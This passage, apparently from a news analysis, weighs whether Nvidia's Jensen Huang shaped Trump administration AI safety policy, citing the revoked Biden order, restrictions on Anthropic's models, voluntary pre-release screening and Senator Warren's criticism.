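Nobody has shown that Huang changed a policy on existential risk. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Trump has since heard views like Huang's from Sacks and other investors. He may have phoned Huang in September because he already agreed with him and wanted an audience to hear it. But the administration has not always kept to the light regulation Huang prefers. In June, Trump restricted Anthropic's models and signed an order for voluntary government screening of new models before their release. Huang told Boak that officials should be very specific about a risk before they set export controls.

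To prove that Huang influenced policy, someone would have to identify a safety measure that officials were ready to adopt and show that they dropped it after hearing from him. Records of his calls or testimony under oath could provide that evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has complained that Huang did not testify before a Senate committee although he had time for a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head.
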